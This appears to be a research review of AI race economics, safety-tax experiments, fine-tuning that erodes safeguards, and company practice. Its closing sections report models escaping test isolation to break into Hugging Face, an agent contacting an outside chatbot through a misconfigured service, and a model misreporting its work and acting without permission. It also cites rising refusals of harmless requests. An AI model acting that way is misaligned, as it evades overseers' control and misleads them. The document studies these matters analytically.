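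A year's delay with no extra safety spending lowers the risk more than multiplying safety spending by five. If developers had to spend 25% on safety and also accept a common research limit, the risk would be 4.1%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the limit.

Gan points out that developers offset part of the safety floor's effect by racing faster. When the technology is safer, a month of delay prevents less harm, so they have less reason to wait. But the faster race explains only a small part of the shortfall. Judging by his results for more productive safety research, the 25% floor would have cut the risk to roughly 46% if developers had kept research at 50%. Racing faster adds back about 8 percentage points.

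The larger part comes from how safety knowledge grows. Gan assumes that half of it accumulates without dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Five times the compute therefore speeds up learning by only 62%, while nearly quadrupling the time nearly quadruples the knowledge. A floor would achieve more if extra compute sped up safety research more.

The model probably also exaggerates how much developers would speed up. Under the 25% floor, they put all their remaining compute into research and serve no customers, because their payoffs do not include customer revenue. A real developer would have to give up that revenue to race as hard.

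### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. The US President signed it with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip company Nvidia. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
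- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text suggests that governments might later write the steps into law. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still lower the risk by getting developers to do more safety work, but the safety floors in the table show that this achieves little. Audits might also make safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept their old pace, but they would raise their research share to 61%, and the risk would be 66%. Making the four layers compulsory would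 not change this, since developers would still choose their own speed.

This argument's weak point is that an audit in the model can't stop a company from going ahead with its next system. If an auditor found a dangerous flaw and the board committee delayed the next system until engineers had fixed it, the accord would slow development in practice. Gan says his model does not measure how well the monitoring works. His result therefore applies to audits that change how much safety work a company does without changing when it goes ahead.

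A voluntary pledge to go slower would also fail in this model, because each developer could gain by breaking it. If one developer kept to the common limit anyway, its rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from a limit that binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible promises, since in their model rivals respond to one developer's caution by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small.

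Gan finds that developers could also reach the common pace if they all published their capability research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's work would bring everyone closer to the same danger. But delays in publishing would bring back part of the race, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, not results. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research, and then set the value of a head start so that they would choose to. What the model adds is the comparison with other rules, and that comparison is sensitive to several assumptions:

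- **The danger.** If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.
- **The value of a head start.** If a lead counts for half as much, developers put only 8% of compute into research and the risk is 49%. If it counts for twice as much, they put in 95% and the risk is 81%.
- **The length of the takeoff.** If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 and the risk falls to 4%. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of a head start leads developers to choose a 50% research share.
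- **Learning about safety.** If safety knowledge does not grow, delay only adds months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development.

The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff happens. That is reasonable, but someone who puts the risk at 8% even given such a takeoff can't use his main numbers.

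The results also depend on how heavily developers discount future income. Gan assumes a rate of 3% a year, which is low for a risky industry. His results imply that at 33% a year, the best common rule for the developers would allow 3.1% of compute for research, shorten the takeoff to about 37 months and leave a 33% risk of catastrophe. Impatient developers would accept this risk even if they cooperated perfectly, so a regulator would have to set the limit in the public's interest instead of just enforcing the one developers want.

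### When developers can watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down or punish a rival that breaks a promise. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms respond to each other, but only by stopping permanently. Both advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies and disappears once both have stopped.

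The race ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once both reach a point where one more step would not be worth the danger even if the rival stood still, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Competition therefore makes the technology more dangerous only up to that point, though the firms go at least as far as a firm with no serious rival would.

If news travels slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If news is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. If news is fast and two firms are each certain that the other is sensible, both stop in every equilibrium, usually soon after the limit.

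This result changes if each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. When firms learn sooner whether their rival has stopped, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a sensible rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees the rival stop, and if both firms do that, neither stops.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average if the race continued. If each firm gives the other only an 8% chance of being sensible, their formulas give these results:

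| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| Between about 2.3 and 4 | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | The firms always race forever |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first pays if the rival is likely enough to hold out, and sensible firms usually stop |

A modest improvement in monitoring can destroy cooperation between firms that a larger improvement would restore. If the firms had little trust in each other, a quarterly audit might sustain cooperation less well than an annual one. This would not happen if a law stopped both firms at once, because neither would have to stop first.

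A month later, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and capability is dangerous only above the level that safety research can handle. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms keep pace with safety. Keeping pace gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off doing it if racing would bring a constant danger of more than 10% a year. If safety advanced three-quarters as fast as a racing firm, this threshold would drop to 5%. The danger may have to be higher to remove each firm's temptation to race ahead alone.

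Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which firms hold back, is. In between, either can happen, depending on firms' expectations. Firms can therefore hold back without government intervention, a possibility Gan's model excludes because its firms cannot react to each other. But pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can develop its technology in secret, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Audits that revealed what firms had built internally could make pacing easier to sustain, even if they set no limit on speed.

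The two approaches also differ on the effect of better safety research. In Gan's model, it makes developers race faster, because a month of delay then prevents less harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it makes pacing more attractive, because firms that keep pace with safety can then grow faster. Which model is more realistic depends partly on whether there is a speed at which development is safe.

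### Deploying too early or too late

Speed also matters once a system exists. Choi and colleagues found that competition can make firms deploy too early or too late. In their model, two firms can release a system now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. The first to release a safe system keeps more than half of the market.

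Two invented examples show how both mistakes arise. In each, the two firms' systems have the same 10% chance of being unsafe because they rely on similar technology. A safe product earns 1 in each period, and the first firm to release keeps 70% of the market. In the first example, testing finds every fault and an unsafe release costs 10. In the second, testing finds three-quarters of faults and an unsafe release costs 15. The table gives the profits calculated from the model.

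| What the firms do | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.45 each | 0.12 each |
| Both release now | 0.40 each | 0.15 each |
| One releases now, the other tests | 0.53 and 0.27 | 0.03 and 0.27 |

In the first case, both firms would do best by testing, but each gains by releasing early, so both do and make 0.40. In the second, testing is less reliable, and both would do better to release early and learn from the result. But each would rather let the other take the risk, so both wait and make 0.12. A rule that delayed release would help the firms in the first case and change nothing in the second, where both already wait.

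Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm a firm should pay for. A single firm releases its product at the socially best time if its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the consumer benefit per unit of profit. For example, if a catastrophe would cost society 100 and consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the right liability is 25. Making the firm pay the full 100 would delay useful products too long, because the firm does not receive the consumers' gains.

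With two firms, this liability aligns only their joint interest with society's, so each can still gain by releasing its system first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of going first and the similarity between systems. Where governments can't do that, they see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act. They worry more about early release than late release because they focus on cases where the harm to society is large.

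### Which rules work in a race

In the central paper by Laufer and colleagues, a safety floor on both the developer and the specialist can work as a commitment device because each firm gains from the other's safety work. Racing developers also gain from each other's caution, but a developer that is cautious lowers its own chance of winning the prize. A commitment device for a race therefore has to keep developers from getting ahead of one another.

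| Rule | Lowers the danger when | Does little or does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | It limits how dangerous a system may be | It sets only how much developers spend on safety (Gan) |
| Speed limit | It binds every developer and safety improves with time (Gan) | It binds only one developer, or waiting teaches nobody anything (Gan) |
| Audits | They reveal hidden capabilities to rivals that can respond (Fudenberg and Koh) | They leave speed free (Gan), or firms doubt that rivals will ever stop (Fudenberg and Koh) |
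| Fewer competitors | Fragmentation moves resources into speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Two rivals remain and the more reckless one sets the danger (Polborn) |

The first row depends on what a regulator measures. Gan's floor sets the minimum compute for safety research, and developers can meet it while racing. A floor on the resulting safety would also limit speed, because a developer that could not yet meet it would have to wait. In one regime in the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judges that this would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. But the assessors would have to estimate the risk of a system that nobody has used, which is much harder than counting chips.

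Having fewer competitors lowers the risk in Gan's main case, from 81% with four racing developers to 75% with three and 53% with two. Polborn (2025) reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where players choose how tightly to restrain a technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more powerful, but the loosest player determines everyone's risk of catastrophe. A single developer is the most careful, but two are more reckless than three or more if winning is worth less to a player than avoiding the catastrophe.

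The models differ in who bears the extra danger. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restraint beyond everyone else's raises the risk by the full amount, however many rivals it has, but the same step improves its chance of winning by less when there are more players. The improvement is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. In Gan's main case, each new developer makes the others responsible for a smaller part of the danger, so all of them race harder. When Gan instead assigns each developer a fixed amount of danger, their research shares can fall as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, with up to five developers.

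A regulator deciding whether to let two of three AI developers merge would need to know whether each developer adds to the total risk or the risk depends mainly on the most reckless one.

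## What controlled experiments on people and AI models show

Race models rest on assumptions about how developers respond to rivals, and in the central model, by Laufer and colleagues, firms can raise safety and performance separately. Experiments can test parts of both assumptions. Researchers have paid people to play a simplified AI race, and they have trained AI models to be safer and then measured the effect on their other abilities.

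### A race between SAFE and UNSAFE development

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two developers racing towards a large prize. In each round, a developer plays SAFE, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two also share a smaller income from each round in proportion to their speed. If that income is 4 and s is 1.5, a developer's payoff for the round is:

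| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

For example, a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE rival gets 40% of the income, or 1.6, and pays 1 for safety. Playing UNSAFE earns 1.4 more than playing SAFE, whatever the rival does, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. The chance of a setback is p_r for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, and proportionally lower for one that does so only some of the time.

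Two UNSAFE developers reach the prize s times as fast as two SAFE ones, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, both developers therefore do better if both play SAFE than if both play UNSAFE, provided p_r is above 1 − 1/s. In the same case, Han and colleagues find that safe play tends to spread only if p_r is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), assuming that players imitate others who earn more.

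With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the players would earn more if everyone played SAFE, but they end up playing UNSAFE, so a safety rule could help them. Below 33%, the same rule would reduce their earnings. These conclusions are based only on the players' earnings, not on harm to anyone else.

They also assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), unsafe play was much less common when a few developers had many more competitors than the rest.

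### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each played one race against a stranger, with the payoffs in the table. Races lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

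Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played UNSAFE, multiplied by their group's maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more cautious with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They also predicted that people's choices in a separate gambling task would be related to how often they played UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction.

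| Maximum risk | Players analysed | UNSAFE choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose UNSAFE significantly more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

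The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays SAFE. A player who also always plays SAFE ties and earns 59. A player who plays UNSAFE once wins by half a step, for an expected payoff of about 103 if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 if it is 90%. A high maximum risk therefore hardly deters a player who only wants to get slightly ahead, though it makes constant UNSAFE play a bad idea.

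### Rivals' choices and falling behind

The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better than the maximum risk did. In a model without interaction terms, a player whose rival had just played UNSAFE had about 2.4 times the odds of doing the same, which would raise a 48% chance to about 69%. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's race models, in which firms respond to each other, better than Gan's, in which they do not.

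The finding in the paper's title, that players who fall behind take more risks, is less well supported. In the most detailed analysis, a one-step lead cut the odds of playing UNSAFE by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played SAFE. When both had just played UNSAFE, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds. In the simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play UNSAFE.

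One difficulty is that players get ahead by playing UNSAFE, so being ahead is also a sign that a player is inclined to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han say these analyses were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

The rules also give players who are behind a reason to take risks. A player certain to lose earns 1.4 more per round by playing UNSAFE and cannot suffer a setback, whereas a real developer in second place can still cause an accident and face the consequences. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without competition.

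### Can online players stand in for companies?

*Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) reviewed economic experiments on groups other than the usual students, including children, older people and professionals. Most effects ran in the same direction across groups, but their sizes often differed. This suggests that companies are more likely to share the tendency to answer a rival's UNSAFE move with their own than to show the same 2.4-fold increase in the odds.

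Experience can bring people's play much closer to equilibrium, though. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, had professional footballers and college students play a laboratory game with the same structure as a situation in football. The professionals played very close to the theoretical equilibrium, while the students did not. Executives who decide when to release an AI model might likewise see the value of a single UNSAFE move sooner than first-time players.

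Students are not necessarily worse subjects than the general public. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes students as closer to the economist's ideal of a rational actor, and suggests that experiments on them could provide upper or lower bounds on how other people behave. But neither students nor Prolific users face the pressures a company does. The players in the race had a few pounds at stake, with no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about and no board to persuade.

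### What safety training does to reasoning

Experiments on AI models can measure the safety tax more directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

Because of the maximum, the tax is zero if reasoning improves, so a firm that wanted to know whether safety work also helped performance would have to look at the change in reasoning.

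Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how safety training affects large reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained a model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of examples, one with a short, fixed line of reasoning before each refusal and one with longer reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 new harmful requests.

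| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. The longer examples did much less damage to its reasoning, but were also far less effective at preventing harmful answers.

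In the central model's terms, this is a positive interaction cost, because a developer that wanted both the safety and the original accuracy would have to pay for more training to recover the lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how large that cost is, because Huang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy and not the price of restoring it.

The tax also varied between models. The reasoned refusals reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy on difficult science questions by only 1 percentage point, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 percentage points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

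### Reducing the tax

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the reasoned refusals, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled its own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by rewriting existing safety examples in the style of the model being trained. This raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and 21.2% over ordinary training on the same two datasets, while maintaining safety. The model lost more reasoning ability the less the examples resembled its own writing. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning when a model generates its own safety examples.

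Much of the tax in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from the choice of training examples. A firm that knows how to prepare better examples faces a lower interaction cost, so the cost depends on expertise as well as technology.

Sun and colleagues instead change the training procedure. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each of which has a direction. Their method calculates one direction that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning:

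corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

The dot product g_s · g_r is negative when the directions conflict. Otherwise the minimum is zero and the safety step does not change. The correction protects reasoning only approximately, because it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size.

They applied this to versions of DeepSeek-R1 and also trained them on reasoning problems and on harmless requests that look dangerous. In the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The average score for mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed, from 65.5 to 64.8, so the interaction cost for these abilities was close to zero.

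But in a separate set of tests, the model also refused more harmless requests. The share it refused rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and to 47.7% in a version without the training meant to prevent such refusals. A hospital would count these refusals as poor performance. Whether this method has a safety tax therefore depends on whether performance means solving mathematics problems or doing what users ask.

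*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods available at the time reduced the tax but left a slight loss of performance. The later results for reasoning are better, but the extra refusals show that a loss can reappear in another test.

### When safety and performance rise together

Developers can also add safety earlier in a model's development. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, did so between the initial training on large amounts of text and the training to follow instructions. They had the model write out the goal, relevant facts and possible consequences for both dangerous requests and ordinary problems, then trained it on the results. Qwen3-4B's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, while its average score on general tasks rose from 47.6 to 73.1.

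The mixture improved both safety and performance, which looks like a strongly negative interaction cost. But about three-quarters of the prompts were ordinary ones, so the result does not show that the safety examples improved performance. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on dangerous prompts, harmful compliance fell to zero, but refusals of harmless requests rose sharply and general performance fell.

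A comparison from a later stage isolates the safety examples better. Zhao and colleagues gave the same mid-trained model further training on about 10,000 examples and varied only their content:

| Further training of Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests that succeed | General performance |
|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 7.6% | 74.9 |
| Half general, half safety | 5.5% | 74.9 |
| Safety examples only | 4.5% | 75.3 |

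Replacing general examples with safety examples made the model safer and left its performance almost unchanged, so the interaction cost at this stage was roughly zero. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding material about well-behaved AI to a model's initial training had a similarly small effect on its general abilities.

*SpecAlign* (2026) gives better evidence that making a model safer can also improve its performance. It trained a Llama model on synthetic examples based on nine sets of written rules. Unsafe answers became less common with eight of the sets and stayed the same with the ninth, while scores for following instructions, answering factual questions and holding a conversation never fell. However, several scores move in steps of about 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that those tests had only around 59 questions each.

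| Experiment | Change in performance | Implied interaction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | Reasoning fell from 63.4 to 32.5 | Strongly positive |
| Huang and colleagues, reasoned refusals | Reasoning fell from 63.4 to 56.3 | Positive |
| Sun and colleagues | General abilities barely changed, but harmless refusals rose | About zero for general abilities, positive for helpfulness |
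| *Alignment Pretraining* | Marginal | About zero |
| Zhao and colleagues, safety instead of general examples | 74.9 to 75.3 | About zero |
| *SpecAlign* | Equal or higher scores | Negative, from small tests |

These experiments do not support a single value for the interaction cost, or even a single sign. They cover refusals and similar behaviour in models that are mostly far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They provide little evidence about the cost of other safety work, such as clinical validation or human review.

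### What adaptation does to a model's safety

The central model also assumes that a specialist can add to the developer's safety but cannot reduce it. But Qi and colleagues found as early as 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that, in that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model gave more harmful responses after training on general-purpose instructions.

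Newer models still have this problem, including in medicine. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares Qwen3 models with medical versions built from them. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger model's score fell further. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, and that results were similar after general instruction training.

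Fine-tuning often makes models less safe, but not always. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Safety improved in one family of medical models, fell in three, and depended on model size in another.

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance in 216 training runs. Among the models that already had safety training, ordinary adaptation raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for a Gemma model adapted to healthcare. Mixing safety examples into the training data made matters worse, raising the share by an average of 9.6 points, so a specialist can pay for safety work and end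 up with a less safe product.

An earlier version of that study reported a much larger loss for one model because the scoring program counted many of the model's refusals as harmful answers. The program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model used curly ones.

How much safety a model keeps after further training also depends on how the developer trained it beforehand. Zhao and colleagues took an ordinary version and a mid-trained version of Qwen3-4B and trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. Leaving safety out of this training lowered the ordinary version's final safety score by 13.2 points, but the mid-trained version's by only 1.4. Two developers' models could score equally well on a safety test and still need very different amounts of work from specialists to restore their safety.

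If adaptation erodes safety, a safety floor for the developer alone no longer guarantees that the finished product meets it. Suppose customers pay 1 for a unit of performance and nothing for safety, and the developer and specialist have unit costs and split revenue evenly. The specialist adds 0.25 of performance. If each unit it adds removes 0.4 units of safety and the developer just meets a floor of 0.4, the finished product has a safety level of 0.3. A floor on the finished product would make the specialist restore the lost safety, which is a reason to test products after adaptation even if the original model passed.

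### Can tests tell safety from performance?

All of these measurements depend on safety tests measuring something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests this by comparing results on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with general capabilities across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with both capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model, with no extra safety work, which is the practice the title refers to.

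Later results show that safety and capability can also move in opposite directions. The reasoning training that Huang and colleagues examined raised accuracy by 23 points and harmful answers by 44. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that two Phi-4 reasoning models did well on reasoning tests but performed much worse on safety than models trained specifically for it. The correlation can still hold across many tests and models despite these exceptions, but they show that a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can measure something that capability alone does not provide.

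*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) addresses the concern about safetywashing by grouping benchmark questions by meaning. This can reveal subjects that the tests miss or duplicate, but it does not settle the concern, because scores on similar questions can still rise with capability.

Researchers disagree about which attribute some tests measure. TruthfulQA asks questions that often lead language models to repeat common falsehoods. Paramkusham uses it to measure trustworthiness, while Zhao and colleagues include it in their average for general performance. A higher TruthfulQA score would therefore count as a safety improvement in the first study and a performance improvement in the second.

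A different weakness of refusal tests is that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A model may also become less harmful by becoming less able. When Huang and colleagues asked a model for a Spanish swear word, the original version found it, while the version trained on reasoned refusals tried to answer but got it wrong. On a more dangerous question, the same failure would reduce harm even though the model was no more cautious.

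A test that mixes the two attributes would also weaken a safety floor. Suppose a regulator's test score equals safety plus half of performance. In the example with unit costs and equal prices, the unregulated product has 0.5 of each attribute, so it scores 0.75. If the regulator requires a score of 1 and the developer keeps to its plans, the specialist does best by adding 0.2 of safety and 0.1 of performance. A fifth of the required 0.25 increase in the score then comes from performance.

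## What AI companies and their customers do in practice

Researchers can train two copies of a small model that differ only in a safeguard. AI companies rarely publish such a comparison for the models they sell, so their decisions are weaker evidence of how much safeguards reduce performance. But those decisions involve far more capable systems and real revenue.

### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

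The Chinese developer Moonshot did publish a comparison of this kind when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse, but also tested a version trained with that material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

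| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cut | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

The cut doubled the share of tasks that Moonshot's model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It probably made less difference to attackers, who can use whichever open model is best at hacking. DeepSeek's model already solved 85.7% of the tasks, the most of any open model in the table. Releasing the uncut version would therefore have raised the best open score by 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 points by which the cut lowered Moonshot's score.

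A company that wanted to test its own defences would count a cut in an AI system's hacking ability as a loss of performance. For hacking, then, economic models that tie harm to capability fit better than those that separate safety from performance.

It is unclear whether the cut also made K3.1 Pro worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website reports a score of 61.2% on an internal coding test, up from 55.95% for K3. But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, so its coding could have improved even if the cut held it back. It would be more useful to compare the released and uncut versions on the same coding test.

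Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. With the weights, outsiders can test the released model but not the uncut version. They can also try to train the cut material back in. Laufer and colleagues rule this out in their central economic model by assuming that a specialist never lowers safety.

### Restricting requests or users

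A developer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to remove an ability for everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards that send some requests for Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. A customer's loss of performance depends on the share of its requests that are diverted. As an invented example, suppose the weaker model succeeds 20 percentage points less often on these requests. If Anthropic diverts 1% of all requests, average success falls by only 0.2 points, but a security firm with half its requests diverted loses 10 points. An economic model that applies the average safety tax to every customer would leave out nearly all of that firm's loss.

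OpenAI also limits some stronger abilities to people it has vetted. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes two programmes that do this, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Moonshot could not enforce either kind of restriction on a model that people run on their own computers, which may be why it made its cut during training.

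### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than the previous model on two kinds of safety test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

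*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The trade-off looks like a positive interaction cost. Persistence helps a model finish a task but can also lead it past the limits a user has set, and a developer has to do extra work to get the persistence without the unauthorised behaviour.

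Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made OpenAI's customers wait only about a month longer for an upgrade. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, as Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even the one-month delay is a poor measure of what OpenAI lost to the safety problem, because the company would have been developing its next model anyway.

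The decision resembles a safety floor that a company sets for itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has included written floors since December 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards even during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI systems, found that such policies commonly include commitments to halt development when safeguards are not ready.

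A floor of this kind is a weak commitment device because it does not bind rivals and the company can change it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, though a board committee supervises their decisions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rewrite can raise or lower a floor, and in either case rivals can't rely on the old one.

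### What slowing down cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two events that came before the rewrite. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

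OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of that work. The monitoring uses resources that could have gone into speed, as safety research does in the race models.

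In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated an incident and added two more barriers. An AI agent in training had exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours.

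Gan's argument that audits do little in a race assumes that a check can't delay a developer's next system, but in OpenAI's case a check found a fault and training stopped for about 11 days. However, OpenAI did the monitoring itself, and an outside auditor might not have the power to stop training.

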